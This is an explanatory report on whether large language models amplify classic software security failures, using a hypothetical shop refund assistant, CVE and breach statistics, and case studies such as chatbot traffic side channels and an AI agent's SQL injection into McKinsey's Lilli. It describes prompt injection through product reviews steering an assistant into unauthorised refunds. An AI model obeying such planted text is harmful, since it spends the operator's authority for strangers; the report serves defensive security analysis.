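# Security engineering failures in deployed software and whether large language models amplify them

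## What security engineering is and what a language model changes in an application

Security engineering is the practice of building systems that keep working as intended when someone tries to abuse them. Engineers have known for decades how to avoid most of the mistakes the field deals with, but attackers still exploit them. For example, a program may accept input without checking it, run with more rights than its task needs, or answer requests from the whole internet when only one office should reach it.

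A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, developers have built such models into search engines, email programs, help desks and coding tools. In an LLM-integrated application, the model receives input while the software runs, and the rest of the program uses its output as an answer, a database query or the choice of what to do next. Drawing on Microsoft's attacks on its own AI products, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that LLMs "amplify existing security risks and introduce new ones". How much they amplify existing risks depends heavily on what the LLM application is compared with.

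### Weaknesses, vulnerabilities and severity

A weakness is a type of mistake, such as SQL injection. MITRE, an American non-profit, numbers these types in a public catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), where SQL injection is CWE-89. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a vulnerability as a flaw in an actual component that results from a weakness and that an attacker can exploit, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability. SQL injection in the order-search page of a particular shop program, for example, is a vulnerability. Publicly known vulnerabilities are numbered separately, in the CVE list.

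SQL is the language programs use to query databases. An injection is possible if, for example, the order-search page pastes whatever a visitor types into a query that ends with "WHERE order_id =". A visitor who types 1042 gets order 1042. A visitor who types "1042 OR 1=1" gets every order in the shop, because the second condition is always true. The page was supposed to pass on only a number, but it also passed on code, which the database engine executed. The database engine is an interpreter, a component that executes the text it receives, as are a command shell, Python's eval function and a web browser. The code had several chances to check that the input was only a number before the interpreter executed it.

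The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. A score of 9.0 or more counts as critical, and 7.0 to 8.9 as high. The score reflects how bad a flaw could be, based on the flaw's own characteristics, and leaves out how often anyone exploits it, so a critical flaw may never cause its owner any trouble beyond the repair. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, which explains the scores in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." When a vendor announces a flaw but withholds some details, the database staff assume the worst case, and they give a flaw with no published details a 10.

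### Two principles from 1975

In 1975, the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder explained in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* why security is hard to get right even for careful people. A secure system must prevent all unauthorized use, which they called "a negative kind of requirement". Showing that a system meets it would require anticipating every possible threat. Ordinary use reveals few flaws because honest users rarely try to do things they aren't allowed to do, so a missing check can go unnoticed for years. Since nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, they offered eight design principles as warnings, not absolute rules. Two of these principles matter most for language models.

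Least privilege means that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". For example, an airline booking agent can make and cancel reservations for passengers whose names the agent can supply, but cannot print the full passenger list. The principle mainly limits the damage from accidents and errors. It also makes misuse of privileges less likely, because privileged programs interact with one another only as much as their work requires.

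Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object, every time. A shop violates this principle if it verifies who is logged in on the order page, but not when the same person edits the order number in the address bar. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded from the principle that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. Without one, it cannot tell whether the requester is allowed access.

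A third principle, fail-safe defaults, is that access should start at none and the designer should add permissions one at a time. A mistake in such a scheme usually denies access to someone who needs it, and that person reports the problem. If the designer instead starts from full access and lists the exceptions, a mistake gives people access they shouldn't have, which is less likely to be reported.

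### One request through two applications

An online shop's support page, written in ordinary code, might handle a refund as follows. A customer whose order arrived broken logs in, picks "refund" from a menu and types the order number. The program checks that the number contains only digits, then looks up the order with a parameterised query. The developer has fixed the structure of this query in advance, with a slot for the number, so the database cannot treat the customer's input as a command. The program also checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer and that the refund is no larger than the price. Beside the form, the page shows a help article and a few product reviews, with special characters neutralised so that the browser displays them as text and doesn't run them as code. The page then calls the refund function, which sends the money, and the log records who requested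 it.

Now the shop replaces the form with an assistant built on an LLM. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes such applications as taking in natural language, using the model to turn it into a plan of action, and carrying out the plan through tools. A tool is a function of the application that the model can call, such as one that looks up an order, issues a refund or sends an email. The model only outputs text that names a tool and supplies the arguments, and the application's code then runs the function. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model "repeatedly calling tools in a loop", with the result of each call going back into the model's input until the task is finished.

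The customer writes, "Order 1042 came broken, I'd like my money back." The login still works as before, but the digits check is gone because the assistant is meant to accept free text, and no simple rule separates acceptable sentences from dangerous ones.

Next the application searches the shop's help articles, old support tickets and product reviews, and pastes the most relevant passages into the model's input alongside the developer's instructions. The old page only displayed these documents. Models do not reliably separate instructions from data, so a sentence that a stranger left in a product review can now influence what the assistant does. The application therefore needs a check where it needed none before, which is easy to overlook because the developer removed no existing check.

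The model's output can also remove protections. If the assistant looks up orders by writing its own SQL, the application loses the parameterised query, because the model now supplies the query structure that the developer used to set in advance. If the assistant's replies may contain links and formatting, the page has to let the browser interpret some of that markup, and the developer drops the step that neutralised special characters.

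Most of the financial risk is in the tool call. On the old page, the page's own code checked who owned the order, and the refund function accepted whatever the page passed to it. That is sloppy, but it works as long as every request comes through the page. The assistant bypasses the page. The refund function receives an order number and an amount from the model's output and runs with the shop's rights, not the customer's, so the assistant may become a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its rights for someone who lacks them. Saltzer and Schroeder's requirement fails here because the request could originate with the customer or with whoever wrote the review, and the log will record only that the assistant made a refund.

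Some applications protect data only by accident. In a hypothetical case similar to one in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a shop's internal interface sends more data than the web page displays, including session identifiers and internal customer numbers. The page leaves those fields out, but an assistant that receives the same data can repeat them to anyone who asks for the technical details of an order.

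An application can avoid this by limiting what the model can do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a support chatbot whose model can only choose among three actions: fetching a link to the customer's last order, pointing the customer to the password settings, or pointing them to the payment settings. The results of these actions are not fed back to the model. This design keeps nearly all of the old page's checks, but the chatbot is much less useful than an assistant that can sort out a complaint.

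Where the assistant does have wide powers, both principles become harder to apply, even for a developer who takes them seriously. Least privilege depends on someone knowing the job in advance. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent told to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs to open one page and write in one box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the right permissions change, and something has to work out the new set while the agent's input already contains text from strangers. Complete mediation is harder because an agent that operates a browser through clicks and keystrokes offers no natural place to put the check, and a rule about mouse clicks is a poor way to forbid an action such as a refund.

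Christodorescu and colleagues object to having the model do the checking, by instructing or training it to refuse improper requests, because a guard who turns away 99% of unauthorized requests leaves the remaining 1% for attackers to exploit. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries a hundred times gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A correct ownership check in ordinary code refuses every unauthorized attempt, however many the attacker makes.

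### When a weakness counts as amplified

The walk-through suggests a test, which is to replace the LLM with ordinary code that does the same job and see whether the weakness remains. The weakness is new if it disappears, amplified if it remains but was easier for attackers to reach or more harmful with the LLM, and unchanged if the replacement makes no difference.

Other researchers draw similar distinctions. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, count a classical flaw such as SQL injection as an LLM problem only when the model changes the attack path or the impact. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, come closest to the test when they ask whether the exploit needs the model to do anything. They call the flaw an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability if it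 does, and an LLM-ecosystem vulnerability if the flaw is merely in LLM software. Their example of the latter is a flaw in Transformers, a widely used library for running models, where a malicious model file can run an attacker's code as the library loads it, before the model has produced any output.

Whether an attack goes through the model and whether the model makes the attack easier or more damaging are separate questions, though they usually have the same answer. Suppose a homework helper has a model turn "what is 15% of 80?" into a Python expression and then runs the output. An attack on it goes through the model, but a version without a model that ran whatever the pupil typed would be just as easy to attack. Conversely, an intruder can get into a server with no password without going through a model, but if that server holds an assistant's credentials for the company's email and files,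 the intruder gets far more than the server would have offered without the assistant.

The comparison becomes sharper with a little arithmetic. Let p be the probability that someone exploits a flaw within a year, and h the harm if they do, in money. The expected loss is

L = p × h

With the subscript 0 for the ordinary version and 1 for the version with the LLM, amplification is the ratio of the two losses:

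A = L₁ / L₀ = (p₁ / p₀) × (h₁ / h₀)

The first factor measures reach and the second measures damage. A ratio of 1 means the flaw is unchanged, and a ratio above 1 means the model has amplified it. A ratio below 1 means the model has made the application safer, which can happen when it replaces a less secure component. If L₀ is zero and L₁ is not, the ratio is undefined and the flaw is new.

Here is the support application again, with numbers that are purely illustrative.

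| Flaw | Ordinary code (p × h) | With an LLM (p × h) | Ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten administration page, open to the internet | 5% × $100,000 = $5,000 | 5% × $100,000 = $5,000 | 1 | Unchanged |
| Refund function that does not check who owns the order | 2% × $50,000 = $1,000 | 10% × $200,000 = $20,000 | 20 | Amplified |
| Instructions hidden in a product review | $0 | 4% × $50,000 = $2,000 | none | New |

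In the middle row, an attacker on the old site has to find the refund function's address and write a request to it by hand. On the new site a chat message is enough, which makes the probability five times higher. The harm is four times higher because the developer also let the assistant read customer records to make it more helpful. Removing that access lowers the ratio from 20 to 5, even though the model is just as easy to fool. Checking ownership inside the refund function, as complete mediation required from the start, removes the flaw from both versions.

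*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a rule of thumb for h₁, which is to assume the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the assistant's tools. Because the harm depends on those tools, the same model can be nearly harmless in one product and dangerous in another. Natanzi and Tang give the example of a string of text that has no effect in an isolated chatbot but a large effect in an agent that can write to a database.

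The test's weakness is that its result depends on the choice of replacement. The comparison is fair only if the same developer builds both versions with the same care. Comparing a carelessly built assistant with a carefully written form mostly measures the difference in care. Some jobs also can't be done by conventional code, such as reading any email and drafting a sensible reply. The realistic alternative is then a human clerk, whom attackers can also fool, or no such service at all. The ratio may be modest when the assistant is compared with a clerk, but if the alternative is no service, every flaw in the assistant is new.

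## How common security failures are in software generally, and why they persist

Whether a language model makes an application less secure depends on how secure it would have been otherwise, and ordinary software is often insecure. The CVE list grew by 40,009 vulnerabilities in 2024, a record at the time, according to Help Net Security's *Download* (2025). SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026) reports more than 67,000 for 2026 by 18 September and a forecast of about 96,000 for the whole year.

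Attackers use only a small share of these flaws. The security firm VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 422 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025, about 1% (BriefGlance, *VulnCheck Report*, 2026). That share doesn't measure a given company's chance of being attacked, because one flaw in a popular product can expose thousands of companies.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have used. In August 2026 CISA reviewed fiscal years 2024 and 2025 and concluded that opportunistic criminals who scan the internet for known flaws were responsible for most compromises. According to Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026), 41.5% of KEV entries come from "stubborn weaknesses", types of mistake that have appeared on MITRE's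 annual ranking nearly every year since 2019.

### The most common weaknesses

The newest of these rankings, MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), covers 39,080 CVE records from June 2024 to June 2025. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) lists no announcement of a successor as of its latest entry, dated 28 October 2026.

For each weakness, MITRE counts the CVE records that trace back to it and averages their CVSS scores. It rescales both numbers to run from 0 to 1, which gives a frequency F and a severity S, and multiplies them:

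Score = F × S × 100

The most frequent weakness has F = 1. In 2025 that was cross-site scripting, where a page displays one visitor's input so that other visitors' browsers run it as code. Its score was 60.38, so its S was only about 0.6. A weakness of middling severity can therefore top the list if it is common enough. SQL injection came second with 28.72. Since S cannot exceed 1, SQL injection must have been at least about 29% as frequent as cross-site scripting.

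Missing authorization rose five places to fourth in MITRE's Top 25 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses. A program has this weakness if it never checks whether a logged-in user is allowed to do what they ask, like the shop's refund function that doesn't check who owns the order. Its score of 13.28 was close to those of third place (13.64) and fifth place (12.68), according to @IT's *「認可の欠落」が4位に急浮上 「最も危険な脆弱性Top 25」MITREが公開* (2026).

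Some of the movement comes from a change in counting. Until 2024, MITRE folded detailed weaknesses into a simplified set of 130. For 2025 it used the labels in CVE records as their issuers supplied them, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025). Improper privilege management, the weakness closest to a breach of least privilege, had 219 records under the new method and would have had 633 if its subtypes had been included. It dropped off the list, though MITRE thinks it would probably have stayed on with the larger number.

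MITRE also applied the same formula to 182 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited, and the order changed a great deal. The table shows both rankings, with the 2024 rank in brackets.

| Weakness | What goes wrong | Top 25 rank | Score | Flaws in KEV | Rank among exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | Browsers run a stranger's input as code | 1 (1) | 60.38 | 7 | 10 |
| SQL injection | The database runs input as code | 2 (3) | 28.72 | 4 | Outside top 10 |
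| Cross-site request forgery | A logged-in user's browser sends a request the user never intended | 3 (4) | 13.64 | 0 | Outside top 10 |
| Missing authorization | Nothing checks what the user may do | 4 (9) | 13.28 | 0 | Outside top 10 |
| Out-of-bounds write | The program writes past the memory it reserved | 5 (2) | 12.68 | 12 | 3 |
| Use after free | The program uses memory it has already given back | 7 (8) | 8.47 | 14 | 2 |
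| OS command injection | The command shell runs input as code | 9 (7) | 7.85 | 20 | 1 |
| Missing authentication for a critical function | Nothing checks who the user is | 21 (25) | 3.47 | 11 | 4 |

MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2026) gives several reasons for the difference. Attackers prefer flaws that let them run their own code, and code-scanning tools find some weaknesses more easily than others. The zeros also partly reflect what defenders can detect. An attacker who abuses a missing authorization check sends a request that looks like any other, so monitoring software may not notice it. KEV is therefore a poor guide to how often authorization fails.

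### How breaches begin, and how long flaws stay open

Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the telecoms company's annual Data Breach Investigations Report, covers more than 22,000 breaches from November 2024 to October 2025. Excluding breaches caused by employees' errors or misuse and those whose starting point is unknown, attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31% of cases, up from 20% a year earlier. Stolen or guessed credentials, which had been the most common way in, fell from 22% to 13%. Part of that fall occurred because Verizon began to separately count pretexting, in which an attacker talks someone into granting access, often over the phone. Without this change, credentials would have stood at 16%. Credentials played a part at some stage in 39% of breaches.

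Verizon looked at how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with the KEV flaws in their systems. The organisations fully fixed 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. They patched another 58% on only some of the affected machines and left 16% unfixed. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 to 43 days, and the median number of KEV flaws per organisation rose from 11 to 16.

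Patching can slow even when defenders do no less work. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, analysed more than a billion patching records from customers of the security company Qualys. The median time to close a case, meaning one flaw on one machine, stayed at nine days, but the number of cases rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Verizon's figure of 43 days instead measures the time until an organisation has fixed a flaw everywhere. After four weeks 35% of cases were still open, compared with 27% in 2024. Abbasi concluded that only automated patching, which Qualys sells, can keep up, but Verizon's analysts interpreted the same data as a limit on patching capacity.

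Verizon did not blame AI for the rise in exploited vulnerabilities. Nearly half of the flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue with recent attack activity were under attack almost every day, and 80% of those dated from before 2024, so organisations had had about two years to patch them. Verizon also studied Anthropic's data on 793 threat actors who had misused its Claude models, and found that AI was mostly helping attackers do familiar things faster. Half of the techniques they sought help with already had 55 or more publicly known hacking tools, and less than 2.5% were rare.

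Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), put more weight on AI than its analysts did. It claimed that AI had cut the time attackers need to exploit known flaws from months to hours, but gave no measurement to support this. The analysts' account is better supported for 2025, but it offers little evidence about 2026 because the breaches happened before AI-assisted vulnerability research took off, as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) pointed out.

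### Why known mistakes persist

In *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), the security researcher Ross Anderson argued that security failures have an economic cause, because the people who could prevent them are often not the ones who bear the losses. His best-known example is cash machine fraud. In the United States, a bank had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless it could prove the customer wrong, while in Britain the burden of proof fell on the customer. Because British banks could dismiss complaints, they became careless and suffered more fraud than American banks, even though they spent more on security.

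Software vendors face similar incentives. Customers prefer the product everyone else uses, so the first vendor to reach a large market tends to keep it, and careful security work delays the launch. Buyers also can't easily tell a secure product from an insecure one, so they are unwilling to pay more for security, and even a conscientious vendor struggles to recover the cost of providing it.

This separation appears to be growing. Verizon found that third parties, such as the makers of the software an organisation runs or the companies that store its data, played a part in 48% of breaches, up from 30% a year earlier. CISA wants software producers to take responsibility for their customers' security, and it says old weaknesses persist because of organisational culture. Help Net Security objected that CISA had not explained why years of voluntary pledges by vendors had achieved so little. One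 possible reason, following Anderson's argument, is that a pledge doesn't change who bears the costs.

Memory errors show why security failures persist. Programs written in C and C++ manage memory by hand, and a mistake can let an attacker overwrite data or take control. Newer languages prevent most such errors, but rewriting a large program in one of them can take years, and the vendor would have to pay for that work even though its customers pay for the patching. Verizon found that 89% of organisations in its 2026 dataset had to patch exploited memory-safety flaws, thirty years after a well-known hacker article explained how to use them.

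More testing helps less than one might expect. Anderson imagined a program with a million bugs, each taking an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours can expect to find one. A defender who tests for ten million hours, ten thousand times as long, finds about 10,000, or 1% of the total, so the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is about 1%. Preventing a whole type of mistake avoids this problem because it also removes bugs of that type that nobody has found.

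Unsafe defaults are another reason. Many products start out permissive and rely on the customer to restrict them, contrary to the principle of fail-safe defaults. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes a widely used list of web application risks, ranked security misconfiguration fifth in 2021 and second in 2025. GitLab's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026) reported that misconfiguration affected 3% of tested applications.

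In one cloud dataset Verizon examined, 37% of organisations had an administrator account on a cloud infrastructure service where multi-factor authentication, a second login step, was switched off. On the data storage service Snowflake, the figure was 14%. Verizon thinks customers learned from a wave of thefts from Snowflake accounts in 2024. Snowflake also made the second step the default for new accounts late that year, which may explain part of the difference.

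Excessive permissions are harder to fix than missing multi-factor authentication. Organisations' cloud suppliers took about a month to fix half of the gaps in multi-factor authentication, but almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions. It is easy to see whether multi-factor authentication is on. Deciding which of a cloud account's many permissions are unnecessary requires knowing what the account is for, and Verizon considers this almost impossible in the time that businesses normally have. Organisations were widely failing to enforce least privilege before anyone connected a language model to a cloud account.

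Old dependencies are a third reason. A shop program might use one library to produce invoices, and that library might use another to compress files. The shop program's developer may never have heard of the compression library. When the compression library's author fixes a flaw, the fix protects the shop only after the invoice library adopts it, the shop program's developer updates the program, and the shop owner installs the new version.

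The software company Black Duck found a mean of 581 known vulnerabilities per codebase in its 2026 audit, up from 280 a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Open-source security debt grows across commercial software* (2026). The doubling overstates the change in danger because a few codebases with tens of thousands of flaws pull up the mean, and because developers of the Linux operating system began issuing CVE numbers for their own code in 2024, which added thousands of entries. The share of codebases with at least one critical flaw fell slightly but was still nearly half.

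Veracode (2026), a company that sells code-scanning tools, examined 1.6 million applications and found that 82% of organisations had "security debt", meaning flaws left unfixed for more than a year. Third-party code accounted for 66% of the most dangerous of these flaws. Attackers exploit old flaws too. Of the vulnerabilities CISA added to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue in 2025, 94 dated from 2024 or earlier, and SecurityWeek (2026) reported that the oldest was a 2007 flaw in Microsoft Office.

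### How SQL injection became less common

SQL injection is an example of a mistake that became rarer without programmers becoming much more careful. The security researcher Jeff Forristal described the attack in the hacker magazine *Phrack* in 1998. An early defence was escaping, in which the program marks every quotation mark a visitor types so that the database treats it as ordinary text. Programmers had to remember to do this for every input, and it didn't always work. For example, escaping doesn't change the attack on the shop's order page, "1042 OR 1=1", because it contains no quotation marks.

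A parameterised query, like the one behind the shop's old refund form, does stop this injection. The program sends the query with a placeholder, "WHERE order_id = ?", and sends the visitor's input separately, after the database has worked out what the query does. Depending on the database, "1042 OR 1=1" then produces an error, no result or order 1042 alone, but never everyone's orders.

Safer tools made SQL injection easier to avoid. Web frameworks such as Ruby on Rails and Django, which appeared in the mid-2000s, let developers request a record, such as the order with a given number, without writing the query themselves. The framework builds the query and keeps the input separate from the code. The original MySQL functions in PHP, a language behind a large share of websites, did not support parameterised queries, and PHP 7 removed those functions in 2015. Developers who learned web programming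 after that could avoid most SQL injection even if they had never heard of it.

Some gaps remain. A placeholder can stand for a value but not for a table or column name, so a page that lets visitors choose the sort column still has to build part of its query from input. Frameworks also let developers write SQL by hand when the generated queries are too slow or too limited.

Injection ranked first on OWASP's list in 2017, third in 2021 and fifth in 2025. Its rank fell even though OWASP added cross-site scripting to the category in 2021, but a rank can fall simply because other problems have grown.

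David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre calls SQL injection rare in websites today. Yet it is second on MITRE's 2025 list of software weaknesses, and the number of CVE records for it rose by almost 1,000 in a year. Both can be right, because a CVE record usually describes a flaw in a product that many people can install, such as a shop program or a blog plugin, and a flaw in a website that a company built for itself seldom gets one. Better labelling may also explain some of the increase, since the issuers of CVE records named the underlying weakness in 67% of the records behind the 2025 list, up from 53% a year earlier.

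The number of records is also a poor measure of damage. In 2023 the criminal group Clop used an SQL injection flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to steal data from more than two thousand organisations. MITRE's data counts that flaw once, the same as a flaw in a plugin with fifty users.

Since 2022, SQL injection has been the most common critical flaw in the web applications tested by the security firm Edgescan, according to Help Net Security. It could still be rare, for example if 1% of sites had it and no other critical flaw affected more than 0.5%. Cross-site scripting is far more common, but it usually scores too low to count as critical. "Rare" is therefore a fair description of how often a modern website has SQL injection, but the problem is not solved.

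### AI-written code and faster attacks

Code written by language models probably adds to the number of flaws. In a 2025 test, Veracode gave more than 100 models 80 programming tasks that could be solved securely or insecurely, and 45% of the solutions contained a security flaw. The test did not include human programmers for comparison. In December 2025, CodeRabbit compared 470 proposed changes to open-source projects and found that those written with AI had about 1.7 times as many problems of all kinds as those written by people alone. Both companies sell tools for finding such problems, and neither study shows how many flaws survived review and reached users.

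Attackers are also getting faster. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, counted 146 newly disclosed flaws of high or critical severity that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before. The median time from a flaw's publication to its listing in KEV also fell. These figures don't isolate the effect of AI, and a KEV listing can come well after the first attack. Evidence that AI speeds up the discovery of flaws is stronger for 2026. SC Media said Anthropic's Claude Mythos was among the models that had contributed to the faster pace of vulnerability reports. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes backlogs of reports so large that programmes paying researchers to report bugs have closed, including the one for cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool.

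Faster attacks raise the expected loss from an ordinary flaw, such as a forgotten administration page, whether or not the site has an assistant, so the amplification ratio stays at 1.

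## Ordinary flaws in products built on language models

A product built on a language model also has a web server, a database, a login system and libraries that other people wrote. An attacker can exploit flaws in any of these without involving the model. Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find flaws before outsiders do, warned in January 2025 that discussions of AI security often overlook this. By then it had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Many such flaws come from mistakes that programmers were making long before language models existed. Bullwinkel and colleagues, reporting on the team's work, listed outdated components, careless error handling, unchecked input and output, passwords left in source code, and weakly protected network traffic.

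The team's claim that LLMs amplify existing risks has a plausible mechanism. Agents have more privileges than earlier AI products and can call tools, so attackers have more ways in and can do more harm once they succeed. But the team supported the claim with examples and did not measure whether old flaws are more common or more damaging in products with a model than in those without one.

### An outdated video component

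One of the team's examples is a video-processing service built on generative AI. The service used an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a free program that many products rely on to convert and cut video. That copy had a server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw, which lets an attacker make a server send requests to addresses the attacker chooses.

The team first scanned the services behind the application. It then wrote a malicious m3u8 file, a short text playlist of the addresses from which a player should fetch the pieces of a video. When the team uploaded the file, the server requested those addresses, which could be inside the company's own network. The team then checked the service's responses for details of internal resources.

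Machines on an internal network often respond to requests from one another but not from the internet. The attacker used the video server's position in the network, which made the server a confused deputy.

The developers updated FFmpeg, which removed the known flaw, and moved it into an isolated environment with no network access. The isolation also protects against similar undiscovered flaws, and it follows the principle of least privilege, since a program that converts uploaded files seldom needs to contact other machines.

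If ordinary code replaced the model, as on a site that makes video thumbnails, the same file would reach the same FFmpeg and trigger the same requests. The model played no part, so the amplification ratio is 1.

### What encrypted chatbot replies reveal

The team's other example is harder to classify. A chatbot's reply appears on the screen bit by bit because the server sends each token, a word or a fragment of one, as soon as the model produces it. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, hides what each message says but barely changes its size:

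size of encrypted message = size of original message + constant

Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* gives the example of a reply about Portugal in which a packet of length 95 carried the token "Port" and the next, of length 93, carried "ug". Because 91 of each packet's length was fixed, anyone watching the connection could work out that the tokens were four and two letters long.

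Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, showed that an eavesdropper on the same Wi-Fi network, or at the internet provider, could turn these lengths back into text. Lengths alone fit far too many sentences. For example, "She has a ___ and a ___", with a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun, can be completed in nearly 800,000 ways. The researchers therefore trained a language model to translate sequences of lengths into sentences, with each reconstructed sentence as context for the next. They also trained it on earlier replies from the chatbot under attack, because chatbots reuse stock phrases.

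The researchers reported that they accurately reconstructed 27% of replies and inferred the topic of 53%, but these figures cover only the opening segment of each reply, usually a sentence, where stock phrases are most common. For whole replies the figures were about 9% and 38%. The test for a correct topic was also loose. It counted a sentence about foods that help with mental focus as a match for one about foods that help with weight loss. On topics unlike those in the training data, the success rate for inferring the topic of opening segments fell from 53% to 28%.

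Cloudflare, which runs AI models for its customers, reproduced the researchers' examples but found that accuracy varied greatly across other replies and models. It also pointed out that an eavesdropper cannot check whether a reconstruction is right. Even so, a correct guess at the topic could embarrass or endanger someone who asked about an illness or a crime.

Most of the vendors that the researchers contacted in February 2024 fixed the problem within a month. Cloudflare added a field of random length to every message in the stream, so that packet size no longer revealed token length. This left the model and customers' software unchanged. Cloudflare also added the padding to a gateway that relays traffic from other companies' models, so it could protect their replies too. Retraining a model would not have helped, because the leak arose after the model had produced its text. Bullwinkel and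 colleagues also noted that the attack exploited no weakness in the model.

The model made the leak worse, even though the fix changed only how the text was sent. An ordinary web page sends a finished answer in one piece, which reveals little more than its total size. Chatbots send many small pieces because models are slow and users don't like to wait, and people ask chatbots about subjects they would not raise on most websites. The weakness is older than chatbots. In 2019, researchers reconstructed search queries from the traffic of search engines' autocomplete features.

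Padding hides the size of each message but not its timing. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) used both size and timing to try to identify only the topic of a conversation. They sent 28 models questions about whether money laundering is legal, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers on the encrypted traffic to tell the two sets apart. On a scale where 100% means perfect separation, the classifiers scored above 97% for 17 of the models.

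McDonald and Bar Or then estimated how well the attack would work if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could catch a fifth of these conversations with no false alarms. This projection is uncertain because the experiment had too few unrelated questions to detect a false alarm rate of one in 50,000. At that rate, half of the flagged conversations would be innocent, since the eavesdropper would catch only one real conversation for every 50,000 unrelated ones.

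OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined or never replied. In a test on one model, random padding lowered the classifier's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%, although McDonald and Bar Or judged that exploiting the remaining risk was probably not practical with current attacks.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reported a less reassuring result in *NetEcho*. Their attacker uses the same application as an ordinary customer and records many conversations together with their traffic. The attacker then finds the recordings whose traffic most resembles the victim's, and has language models write and refine a conversation that fits the victim's traffic. On medical and legal applications, the attack recovered on average about 70% of the information in each conversation, including the user's questions.

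Zhang and colleagues found full defences in only one of seven common ways of deploying a chatbot. Most developers who build on another company's model can't add padding, because it requires changes to how the text is streamed. The attack needs preparation for each application, but a medical or legal service narrows the range of likely conversations.

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (September 2026), Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten openly available models that they ran themselves. They used the size, direction and timing of packets to identify the model with 97.7% accuracy, against 10% for random guessing, and the type of request with 76.7%, against about 17%. They assumed that the observer already had sample traffic for every candidate, which makes the task easier than it would be on the open internet.

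Sending each reply all at once would hide the sequence of token lengths, but users would have to wait for the full reply before reading any of it. Providers have mostly used padding or sent several tokens at a time instead, accepting that some information still leaks.

### The database behind McKinsey's chatbot

Lilli is an internal chatbot that the consulting firm McKinsey launched in 2023. More than 43,000 employees can use it to discuss their work and search the firm's research. On 28 February 2026, an AI agent built by CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, found a way into Lilli's database. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* gives the fullest account, and also advertises the company.

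According to CodeWall, the agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses where a program accepts requests. Most required a login, but 22 did not, and one of those saved users' searches to the database.

A search request arrived as JSON, which pairs field names with values, such as "query" with "steel prices". Lilli's code used parameters for the values, so a malicious search term would not have run as SQL. But the code pasted the field names directly into the SQL statement. The web page normally fills in these names, though an attacker who writes the request by hand can replace them with SQL.

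Parameterised queries leave this gap open for column names. The usual remedy is to accept only field names from a fixed list. The agent noticed that the database's error messages repeated the field names it sent. Over fifteen attempts, it learned more of the query's structure from these messages, until the database returned real data. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the whole attack took two hours and cost $20 in AI usage.

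CodeWall listed what the agent could reach:

- 46.5 million chat messages, stored as readable text
- 728,000 files
- 57,000 user accounts
- 3.68 million passages from the research that Lilli searches to answer questions
- 95 configurations for 12 types of model, including the system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave

The agent also combined the SQL injection with a missing ownership check to read individual employees' search histories.

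CodeWall told McKinsey about the flaw on 1 March and says McKinsey closed all the open endpoints the next day. McKinsey told The Stack that it had fixed the flaw within hours and that its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party accessed client data or confidential client information.

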